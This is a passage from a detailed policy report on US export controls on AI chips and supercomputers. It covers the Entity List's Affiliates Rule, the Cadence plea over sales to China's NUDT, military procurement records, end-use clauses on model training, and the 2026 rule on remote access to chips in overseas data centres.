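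BIS therefore had to list each affiliate by name. It listed the telecommunications company Huawei with 68 affiliates in May 2019, then added 46 more that August and another 38 a year later. BIS can take years to list an affiliate, while founders can register a new company in days. It listed the parent group of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, until March 2025. For those two years, a supplier that checked the subsidiaries' names against the list would have found nothing.

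### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS's Affiliates Rule replaced the test of legal separateness with one of ownership. It automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, alone or together. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for sanctions that freeze assets.

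Suppose two listed companies hold 30 and 25 per cent of a buyer. Neither stake is over the threshold alone, but the rule adds them together, and the total of 55 per cent is. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell to the buyer, just as it would to sell to the owners. If the owners' entries differ, the stricter terms apply, even if they belong to the smaller shareholder. For example, if officials review sales to the 30 per cent owner case by case but presume denial for the 25 per cent owner, they presume denial for the buyer.

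Suppose one listed company owns 49 per cent of the buyer and no other listed party has a stake. The rule does not cover the buyer, but BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag, as it does overlapping board members. The exporter must check more carefully whether the goods will reach the listed shareholder, and the government can still list the buyer by name. The requirements are stricter if the exporter knows that the buyer has a listed owner but not how large the stake is. The exporter must then find out the size, apply for a licence or find an exception that covers the sale.

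The rule also applies down chains of ownership, without multiplying the percentages. If the first buyer owns half of a data-centre company, that company is covered too, although the two listed parties' combined economic interest in it is only 27.5 per cent (half of 55). A company wholly owned by the second buyer is not covered, although the listed party's interest in it is 49 per cent. A listed parent with 51 per cent of a subsidiary could therefore take it out of the automatic rule by selling 2 per cent of the shares to a friendly investor. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. With a lower threshold, the parent would have to sell more shares to avoid the rule, but the rule would also cover more firms in which a listed company is only an investor.

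The rule removed much of the certainty that a list of names gives exporters. BIS acknowledged that the government's screening list would no longer be complete, and that exporters would have to research the owners of private companies in countries with poor ownership records. Liability is strict, so an exporter that ships without a required licence breaks the rule even if it did not know who owned the buyer, though its knowledge affects the penalty. BIS argued that firms already researched ownership for Treasury sanctions. It also let affiliates ask for an exemption, and for about two months it allowed certain sales in allied countries and to joint ventures with American or allied partners.

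Estimates of the rule's reach come mainly from companies that sell ownership data. WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities under it, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the list. Its count includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, and only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) put the number of unlisted entities in the "tens of thousands". BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year. The rule could cover this many entities and still lead to so few applications, because many of the subsidiaries may never buy American goods, and a supplier that expects a refusal may drop the customer without applying.

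The rule was in force for six weeks. The Trump administration agreed to suspend it in a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025, according to International Trade Insights (2025), and the one-year suspension began on 10 November. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS left the public comments on the original rule to be addressed in later rulemaking. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked China's matching extension to the eighth round of US-China trade talks.

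During the suspension the older standard applies again, as Mondaq explains, so both buyers in the example are outside the Entity List unless BIS names them. Exporters still have reason to check who owns a buyer. Kharon, another screening company, notes that ownership red flags remain central to what American regulators expect. A red flag obliges the exporter to inquire, but the suspended rule required a licence whatever the inquiry found about the goods' destination.

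### Headquarters and foreign factories

For advanced AI chips, BIS has a test that doesn't depend on a listed owner. Since October 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send the most powerful chips to a company almost anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5. The 2025 notice to Nvidia on the H20 used the same test. A Chinese internet company that has never been on the Entity List therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary.

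This test is broader than the Affiliates Rule because it covers every company with a Chinese parent, innocent or not, but narrower because it applies only to specified chips. Since it depends on where the parent is, it does not cover a Malaysian firm with Malaysian owners, even if the firm plans to send every chip to China.

Ownership and headquarters determine which buyers need a licence, but American rules must also apply to the goods. The EAR normally cover American products wherever they are, and foreign products with enough American content. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes to a Chinese design may contain no American parts, but the foreign direct product rule can still bring it under the EAR because of how the factory made it. Under the Entity List version of the rule, the chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential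 equipment is itself such a product. A listed party whose entry carries a special footnote must also be involved in the transaction, for example as the buyer.

Huawei shows how much the second step matters. Its listing in 2019 restricted American suppliers, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make chips for Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon. BIS closed that route by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in May 2020 and widening it in August. TSMC, which relied on American equipment, stopped supplying Huawei that September. The Affiliates Rule would also have applied these footnote restrictions to subsidiaries. In one of BIS's examples, one listed party owns 35 per cent of a buyer and another owns 15 per cent. Because their stakes add up to 50 per cent, the smaller shareholder's foreign-product restrictions apply to the whole buyer.

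A foreign factory still has to know whom it is working for. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had reportedly produced matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not then on the Entity List, and TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and BIS added Sophgo to the list in January 2025. If Sophgo was acting for Huawei, an ownership test would have covered it only if Huawei or another listed party owned at least half of it, and a company can act as a buyer's agent without such an owner.

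### Cadence and the university's other name

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls by supplying NUDT, the military university that BIS had listed in 2015 over its Tianhe supercomputers. The customer appeared in Cadence's records as Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) contains an agreed account of who knew that CSCC was NUDT.

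Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing on the day it took effect. Three months later the company's head of sales in China warned colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 a sales executive told an NUDT professor that future projects could use the CSCC name or any other. A corporate vice-president for Asia also used the names interchangeably, reporting that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected" when an invitation to an NUDT address bounced.

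Technicians installed the hardware on the university's campus, a military site, and several contracts named NUDT as a party. Some Chinese staff hid the connection from the compliance department, but much of the evidence was already in Cadence's customer databases, which listed NUDT professors with NUDT email addresses. Until 2019 the company had only one export control officer. Sales staff also had money at stake. Commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of the main sales executive's pay in 2020, though they were less than 1.5 per cent for three more senior colleagues.

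Between 2015 and 2020 Cadence made at least 56 unlawful exports, worth about $45.3 million. They included 22 loans of hardware as well as sales of hardware, software and chip designs. Some of the items were not on any control list, and the others named in the agreement were in lightly controlled categories, so Cadence needed a licence mainly because of who the customer was. This requirement was close to a catch-all control in the strict sense.

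The sales came to light after BIS widened its separate controls on military users in 2020, which led Cadence's compliance staff to review their Chinese customers. They could find no public record that CSCC existed, and they noticed the email addresses and the campus installations. Cadence ended the relationship that September, then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. It confirmed that Phytium was legally distinct from NUDT and obtained a signed assurance about Phytium's customers. But CSCC's head had already complained, in a message that senior executives circulated, that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium. Legal status determined whether the Entity List covered an affiliate at the time, but checking it gave Cadence little information about who would use the tools.

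Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium in March 2021, a week before BIS listed it. BIS did not name CSCC as an alias of NUDT until June 2022, more than seven years after it first listed NUDT and nearly two years after Cadence had dropped the CSCC account. Cadence was still responsible because its employees knew that CSCC was NUDT. Before June 2022, the list would not have alerted a supplier that didn't know this.

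Cadence's criminal penalties were a $72.5 million fine and a $45.3 million forfeiture, about $117.8 million in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a civil penalty of $95 million, according to its *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was more than $140 million, about three times the value of the goods. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* notes that the company had not come forward voluntarily and received only partial credit for cooperation. The plea needed a judge's approval. A penalty of this size gives other companies a reason to search their own customer records, but it came a decade after the first shipments, when the university had already had access to the tools for years.

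### What Chinese military buyers still seek

Chinese military units publish many of their tenders and contract awards, which show researchers some of what listed and military buyers obtain. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined more than 66,000 purchase records from April to November 2020. It identified 97 different high-end AI chips in the orders, nearly all designed by American companies, according to The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military is Buying American AI Chips* (2022). At that time most such chips needed no licence for an ordinary Chinese customer, so an intermediary only had to conceal that the real customer was military. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a summary of the study, calls this a limited view of the military's access.

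The chip controls of October 2022 apply to every buyer in China, listed or not. C4ADS (2024), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for WireScreen and traced 374 companies connected to these purchases, including defence universities, state enterprises, shell companies and commercial intermediaries. Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, reports that military units made some 500 attempts to get Nvidia hardware between 2019 and 2025. Some of the units worked on simulating nuclear explosions, and one wanted servers for cracking passwords.

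Not all of those attempts were breaches, since the period begins three years before the chip controls. A tender proves only that a unit wanted a product, and an award names a winning bidder without proving delivery. The Wire China makes this point about its own comparison of Nvidia's Chinese partners with the winners of government contracts. Contracts from listed or military-affiliated bodies to these partners averaged about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000, and not all involved Nvidia products. The average is roughly the price of one server with eight high-end chips. One server is enough for password cracking and many simulations, but training a leading AI model takes thousands. The records are therefore good evidence that small military users keep finding suppliers, but much weaker evidence about whether the controls limit large projects.

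Ownership rules would reach only some of these suppliers, because a reseller can serve a listed customer without being owned by it. Kharon gives the example of Haucore, which bought advanced components from Western firms and sold finished products to Chinese defence customers before BIS listed it. In 2021 Haucore supplied a laser diode to an institute of China's nuclear weapons academy, which was already on the Entity List.

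### What listing does to a company

Economists have studied larger firms, whose accounts might show the effect of a listing. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of the American research organisation MITRE, compares 149 listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. It uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a listed firm's revenue since the year before its listing and subtracts the change over the same years at comparable firms that BIS had not listed. The difference estimates the effect of the listing, provided that revenue in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The paper finds that listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. It finds no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can meet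 its debts, and concludes that listing shrinks companies but on average does not close them.

The conclusion about survival is less secure than the one about size. The 149 firms in the sample are about an eighth of the initial 1,227 Chinese parties. Each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing to be included, so a company that closed within two years of being listed would not be in the sample.

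Albertson and colleagues also infer that listed firms have few ways round the controls, but their data are poor evidence for this. They acknowledge that they could not systematically see whether a listed firm had set up new related companies. If a firm moves its contracts and staff to an unlisted sister company, its own revenue and employment fall, and the control looks successful in their data. Some of the 58 per cent may therefore be relocation rather than real damage. An analysis of whole corporate groups could separate the two, and would also be the best evidence on whether the Affiliates Rule is necessary.

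Studies disagree even on whether a listing raises or lowers a company's innovation. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) followed the patents of 182 listed firms within a sample of about 28,000 Chinese companies. Both the number and the quality of the listed firms' patents fell. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and it was smaller for firms that started with more patents. This suggests that a listing can hurt a company by cutting its research ties, even if the company can still buy the goods.

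Other studies, reviewed by Albertson and colleagues, found that listed firms filed more patents and spent a larger share of their revenue on research. One study in the review found that Chinese firms exposed to an earlier catch-all control, a 2007 American rule on goods for military use in China, raised their research spending by roughly 50 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. The samples and measures differ too much for a count of studies to settle the matter. Research spending may also rise because a firm has to reinvent a part it used to buy, which costs the firm money as well as moving it towards independence.

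The most direct evidence on supply in the same review is a 2025 study by Crosignani and colleagues of American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had placed on one of its lists. These suppliers stopped exporting to Chinese companies altogether, including unlisted ones, and lost market value, profits and jobs. The Chinese customers offset the loss of American supply by forming new relationships with Chinese and other non-American suppliers. Most listed companies can still buy most goods from such suppliers, because BIS has attached the foreign direct product rule to only some of the entries.

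## End-use rules for supercomputers and model training

Part 744 of the EAR also contains clauses based on how goods will be used, so an exporter can need a licence even when its customer is on no list and has no listed owner. The oldest clauses cover weapons of mass destruction. BIS later added clauses on military and intelligence uses and, in October 2022, one on supercomputers. In May 2025 it announced that the weapons and intelligence clauses can apply to training AI models.

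### The weapons and military clauses

Sections 744.2, 744.3 and 744.4 require a licence for goods that the exporter knows are for nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological weapons activities. They apply to anything subject to the EAR, from a vacuum pump to an office computer. In the eCFR text, the nuclear clause is much wider than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's clause on unlisted goods, which mentions only explosive activity. The American clause also covers reactors and fuel plants outside international inspection, and enrichment and reprocessing plants even if inspected. Exports to certain countries are exempt.

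The clause applies to goods used "directly or indirectly" in such work, including research and design, so it can cover a computer that does not become part of a weapon. An exporter that knows a server will simulate a warhead's explosion needs a licence for the server, just as it would for a part of the warhead.

Section 744.6 restricts people rather than goods, and requires "US persons", including American citizens and companies, to get a licence before they support weapons programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (January 2021) extended these limits to certain foreign military-intelligence work, and clarified that they apply even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer therefore needs a licence to knowingly help a Chinese missile laboratory run a computer, even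 if the computer has no American parts.

Section 744.21, on military end uses and end users, covers a broad range of customers but a narrower range of goods. In the edition of the regulations at CustomsMobile, the section has its own list of covered items. BIS can extend the controls beyond that list by notice, as it did for Nvidia and AMD in August 2022.

The military-intelligence clause, § 744.22, has no such list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, it covers any item subject to the EAR that the exporter knows is even partly for a military-intelligence end use or end user in China, Russia and several other countries. The end users are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed services, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.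 The clause defines the end use narrowly, as developing, making, operating or repairing military items that are meant to support one of these organisations. Training an AI model is not obviously any of those things, so to apply the clause to a training run, officials would have to connect the model with a military item or show that the chips were for the intelligence organisation.

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed changing both clauses and adding a control on end users that support the military, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The proposal suggests that officials thought the existing definitions left too much out.

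### What counts as a supercomputer

All these clauses require somebody to know what a computer is for, but the supercomputer clause, § 744.23, depends mainly on how big the computer is. When the Bureau of Industry and Security created the clause in October 2022, it defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (calculations on 64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. That is the volume of 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet tall. Without the volume limit, computers scattered across a whole country could together count as one supercomputer.

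Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 40 trillion calculations a second in single precision and 1 trillion in double precision, close to the published specifications of Nvidia's H20. A Chinese internet company links 6,000 of these chips in a hall 60 feet long, 60 feet wide and 10 feet high.

- Single precision: 6,000 × 40 trillion = 240 petaflops, above the threshold of 200.
- Double precision: 6,000 × 1 trillion = 6 petaflops, far below the threshold of 100.
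- Volume: 60 × 60 × 10 = 36,000 cubic feet, within the limit.

The cluster is a supercomputer because meeting either speed threshold is enough. It would not be one with 4,000 of the same chips, which would reach only 160 petaflops in single precision and 4 in double. The company would also not have a supercomputer if it split its 6,000 chips evenly between two cities, since each site would reach only 120 petaflops in single precision. It could still try to train one model across both sites, although the slower connection between them would make training take longer.

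At the H20's actual single-precision speed of about 44 trillion calculations a second, roughly 4,500 chips are enough to reach the rule's speed threshold for a supercomputer. That helps explain why the government could cite supercomputers as the reason for its 2025 notice to Nvidia, even though the H20 is below the list's main threshold.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter needs a licence for specified categories of chips, computers and components if it knows that the goods will help to develop, build, install, operate, maintain or repair a supercomputer in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Some of these goods are lightly controlled, and an ordinary Chinese customer could often buy them without a licence. The clause also covers parts for a component that will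 go into such a machine. A licence exception that normally lets exporters send replacement parts doesn't apply.

The clause originally covered supercomputers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to the other Group D:5 countries in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A commenter had warned that firms unable to follow such complicated rules would refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS replied in the same document, denying that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it simplified some of them.

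The supercomputer rule applies whatever the machine calculates, so an exporter that knows the machine's size and location need not investigate its purpose. A weather service's supercomputer is covered just as a weapons laboratory's is. For chip factories, § 744.23 also requires a licence if a supplier of certain semiconductor goods knows that they will help a factory in a D:5 country make chips but doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced ones.

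When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the 2022 rule, it expected about five additional applications a year under § 744.23 and 1,600 under the new list controls on advanced chips and computers. It evidently expected the list controls to cover most of the exports it wanted to restrict. The low figure may also reflect the policy of refusing most applications under § 744.23, which discourages exporters from applying.

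### The May 2025 statement on training

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the training of AI models, a use that the older clauses don't mention. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) announced BIS's determination that access to advanced chips for this purpose "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in D:5 countries and Macau. BIS had similarly argued in its 2023 rule that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. The statement describes three situations in which a licence may be necessary.

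In the simplest case, a distributor exports advanced chips to a Malaysian data-centre company, knowing that the company will use them to train models for a party headquartered in China. The distributor may need a licence even though the chips never go to China.

A licence may also be necessary for chips already in Malaysia, because the EAR treat a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. If the data-centre company bought its servers to serve a local bank and later hands them to an operator that it knows will train models for the Chinese party, that transfer may need its own licence even though the original sale was lawful.

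In the remaining situation, a US person, such as an American cloud company or engineer, may need a licence for any contract, service or employment that they know may assist the training. This can apply even if nothing is shipped. The training need not run on American chips, because § 744.6 can apply when the items are not subject to the EAR.

In all three, the licence requirement arises only when there is knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". Training a model for a Chinese retailer therefore does not trigger it unless the exporter learns, for example, that the model will help design missile warheads. The statement covers only training, and only the most advanced chips and equipment containing them, whereas the underlying clauses cover any item subject to the EAR. A missile laboratory that ran a finished model on older processors would fall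 outside the statement's examples, but § 744.3 could still apply.

BIS worded the condition more loosely when it described penalties. It warned that it could put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models "could support" such uses, even if the parties had broken no rule. Almost any capable general model could support some military task, so for a data-centre operator in Malaysia, the threat of listing covers much more than the licence requirement does.

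Lawyers have given the statement more weight than its wording requires. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* accepts that the statement and accompanying guidance are not regulations, but says they set new standards for what companies should know and investigate. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* advises clients to assume that training "for or on behalf of" a Chinese party includes training done for it "directly or indirectly", which would cover a customer who buys through an intermediary. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* goes further, arguing that the documents themselves "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community".

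An exporter can't learn what a particular customer intends from a general warning that AI models can help weapons programmes. But the warning makes it hard for the exporter to argue later that it never considered the possibility, and a prosecutor could combine it with other facts about the customer. The BIS statement adds no prohibition to those in Part 744. It mainly contributes BIS's finding that training can fall under those prohibitions, and explains that they may therefore catch a change of use or a service. The finding fits the nuclear clause best, since that clause covers indirect use. Unless the customer is an intelligence organisation, the finding fits the military-intelligence clause less well, because end use is defined narrowly there.

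The statement still appears to be in effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply* (2025) recorded it as adopted and listed no later change. In the summary of its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security announces the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide, but does not announce the withdrawal of the statement. Withdrawing it would change less than it might seem, because the weapons and military-intelligence clauses would remain.

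### Can anyone tell what a cluster is for?

A weapons clause suits model training less well than it suits centrifuge parts, because a chip's use can change more easily. A finished rotor for a gas centrifuge has few other uses, and even the Optronic tubes plausibly matched a particular casing. Once a part is in a centrifuge, it also tends to stay there, where an inspector can find it. A cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, can train a shopping model and then, a few days later, a target-recognition model, with no visible change to the hardware.

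The clauses also depend on what the exporter knows when it ships, but a developer may train a general model with no military use in mind and sell it to a military customer a year later. Even an honest developer could not have told the exporter the end use, because nobody had chosen it yet.

Technical monitoring can fill only part of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware. Software classifiers that use data on power consumption, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work, and their accuracy falls when a customer divides the training between providers. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training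 from a climate simulation. Meters on the chip could count operations more reliably, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

Even if all of this worked, the classifiers would only separate training from other computing, and the meters would only measure how much computing took place. Neither could distinguish a shopping model from a military one. Ansari concludes that the chip controls depend on verifying end use after the sale but don't provide a way to do it.

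AI end use is nevertheless partly observable. Contracts, email addresses and installation sites showed who was using Cadence's tools, and Chinese military units advertise many of their purchases. Investigators could look for the same kinds of evidence about a training run. But such evidence mostly identifies the customer, and investigators have to infer the purpose, so the end-use clause works much like an end-user clause. It is weakest against a civilian company that also does military work.

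Those who favour capability thresholds reply that regulators don't need to know what a computer is for. If a sufficiently large computer is dangerous in the wrong hands whatever its owner currently plans, regulators can judge it by its size instead of its use. Size is also much easier to check. An exporter can multiply the number of chips by their speed, as in the example above, and an official can repeat the calculation. The supercomputer definition is based on this reasoning, which suits large general models particularly well because the same training run can produce both commercial and military abilities.

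American officials have looked for such a proxy before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes a formula meant to identify the high-end computers with the most significant national security uses. Officials considered counting processors, or adding the speed of memory and connections, but these options were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. They chose double-precision speed as the most meaningful measure, and used the formula to distinguish other computers from "vector" computers, a specialised design they judged more valuable for security work.

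In 2006 the type of computer therefore gave some indication of its purpose. Double precision still does to some extent, because physical simulations often need it and AI training mostly uses lower-precision numbers. But commercial and military AI models both use lower-precision numbers, so no change to the formula will distinguish them.

A threshold also covers machines it shouldn't, such as the weather service's, and misses smaller ones with dangerous uses. Tianhe-2, one of the machines that prompted the 2015 listings over nuclear weapons work, had a theoretical peak of about 55 petaflops in double precision, which would have fallen well short of the 2022 definition. Thresholds also become outdated. According to Ansari, the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold that only rare machines meet in one year may cover common ones a few years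 later.

The threshold is a good substitute for purpose when the concern is the training of very large models, because much of that concern is about the amount of computing itself. It works poorly for specific military tasks that need few chips, where the government still has to know the customer. BIS still considers purpose even for large data centres. The November 2026 rule is based on the amount of computing they supply, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, so someone must still decide whether a model is really for that use.

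### How officials decide applications

When officials review licence applications under the weapons clauses, they first consider how dangerous the use is. In nuclear cases, they consider the buyer's record and stated use, how much the goods matter for nuclear purposes, and whether the importing country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has adequate export controls. The eCFR text sets no formal presumption of denial for these cases. For missile, chemical and biological uses, the EAR direct officials to refuse any export that would make a material contribution to the weapons. Licence applications for military-intelligence uses face a presumption of denial.

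For chips and supercomputers the answer depends more on where the buyer is and what else it could purchase.

| Export | How officials review the application |
|---|---|
| Any item for a nuclear use under § 744.2 | By a list of risk factors, with no fixed presumption |
| Any item for a military-intelligence use or user | Presumption of denial |
| Parts for a Chinese company's supercomputer in China | Presumption of denial in general; case by case if an equivalent foreign product needs no licence under § 744.23 |
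| Parts for a supercomputer in China whose user has its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries, with no Chinese majority owner | Presumption of approval |
| Nvidia H200 or similar chips, from the United States to a user in China | Case by case since January 2026, under conditions |
| The same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Presumption of denial |

The exception for foreign equivalents reflects the commercial argument that refusing an American part does little good if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Nuclear reviewers can consider how significant an item is, but their list of factors doesn't include foreign availability. That list therefore doesn't help a supplier that knows its pump is for a bomb, even if the supplier shows that a competitor would sell one.

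Commercial considerations are even more prominent in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP limit is more than four times the list's main threshold of 4,800. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

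Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the chips' performance before export.

Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. These checks identify users but don't establish what they will train. A promise of good security can hardly help an exporter that already knows its goods are for a missile. With chips, however, the customer's ordinary business may be acceptable, and officials use conditions to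 keep other people from using the machines.

The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with a concern about end use. A Chinese company can train the same model in Shanghai or Singapore, yet its application is more likely to be approved if the chips are going to Shanghai.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires applicants to certify that end-use and end-user controls don't prohibit the transaction. This could be difficult for a large order. Nvidia lists the H200's single-precision speed as 67 trillion calculations a second, so about 3,000 of them in one hall would count as a supercomputer, and under § 744.23 applications to supply a Chinese company's supercomputer generally face a presumption of denial. Under the January rule, its own review policy applies when an application fits more than one, but it is unclear whether this overrides that presumption.

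## End-use rules for chips rented over the internet

A Chinese company that orders H200 chips for its Singapore subsidiary faces a presumption of denial. Until November 2026, it could get around this by renting the same chips from a Singaporean data centre with no Chinese parent. The chips stayed with their owner in Singapore, and the customer received only the results of its calculations. A new end-use clause, § 744.24 of the EAR, has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026.

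### Why renting a chip was not an export

Under the EAR, a licence requirement normally applies when goods are exported from the United States, reexported from one foreign country to another, or transferred to a new user or use within a foreign country. For most of the history of export controls this was enough. A weapons programme had to take delivery of a pump before it could use it, so a government that controlled the delivery also controlled the use. But somebody thousands of miles away can use a computer without taking delivery of it.

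The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS concluded there that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Similarly, BIS did not treat letting a foreigner run a program on an American server as an export, so long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

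Some older rules applied to rented chips. An American engineer or cloud company could need a licence under § 744.6 for knowingly supporting a weapons programme, and the May 2025 statement applied this to model training. The headquarters test covered chips destined for a Chinese company's own premises anywhere in the world. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS said in guidance from June 2026 that this test still applied, even though BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

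None of this covered a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia that bought chips lawfully and rented them to a Chinese company for commercial work. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a rental business of this kind, in which the Singapore firm Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

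### What § 744.24 requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026 without first consulting the public. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for a technical amendment to the EAR. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the official term. An "advanced SI model" in the rule therefore means an advanced AI model.

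An exporter needs a licence under § 744.24 if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere abroad that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to or for a company headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000 across all the chips concerned.

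According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers advanced chips (3A090 on the control list), computers containing them (4A090), some related products classified elsewhere on the list, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is not exempt merely because it has never entered the United States.

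The exporter must have the knowledge at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough. If a distributor sells 2,000 chips to a Thai data centre and has no reason to expect Chinese customers, it does not breach § 744.24 when some appear a year later. (It may need a licence anyway, because the same rule restricts sales to Thailand and four other countries.)

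If a data centre begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, the duty to get a licence falls on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer, even if they took no part in the original sale. BIS can regulate the rental without calling it an export because the chip is subject to the EAR and BIS treats a change in what the chip is used for as a transfer of the chip. The 2009 opinion on cloud services therefore still stands in principle, although Wiley's lawyers think the new rule narrows it materially.

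The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use, not to the data centre's total. On Morrison Foerster's reading, an operator with 50,000 chips could rent a few hundred to Chinese companies without a licence. How to count several customers is less clear, because the preamble refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to volumes supplied to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, none is near the limit alone, but together they exceed it, so a cautious operator will count them together.

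Computing power in different buildings can also count together. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centers" as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Large cloud companies run many of their sites this way, so they may have to count Chinese customers across a whole region. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

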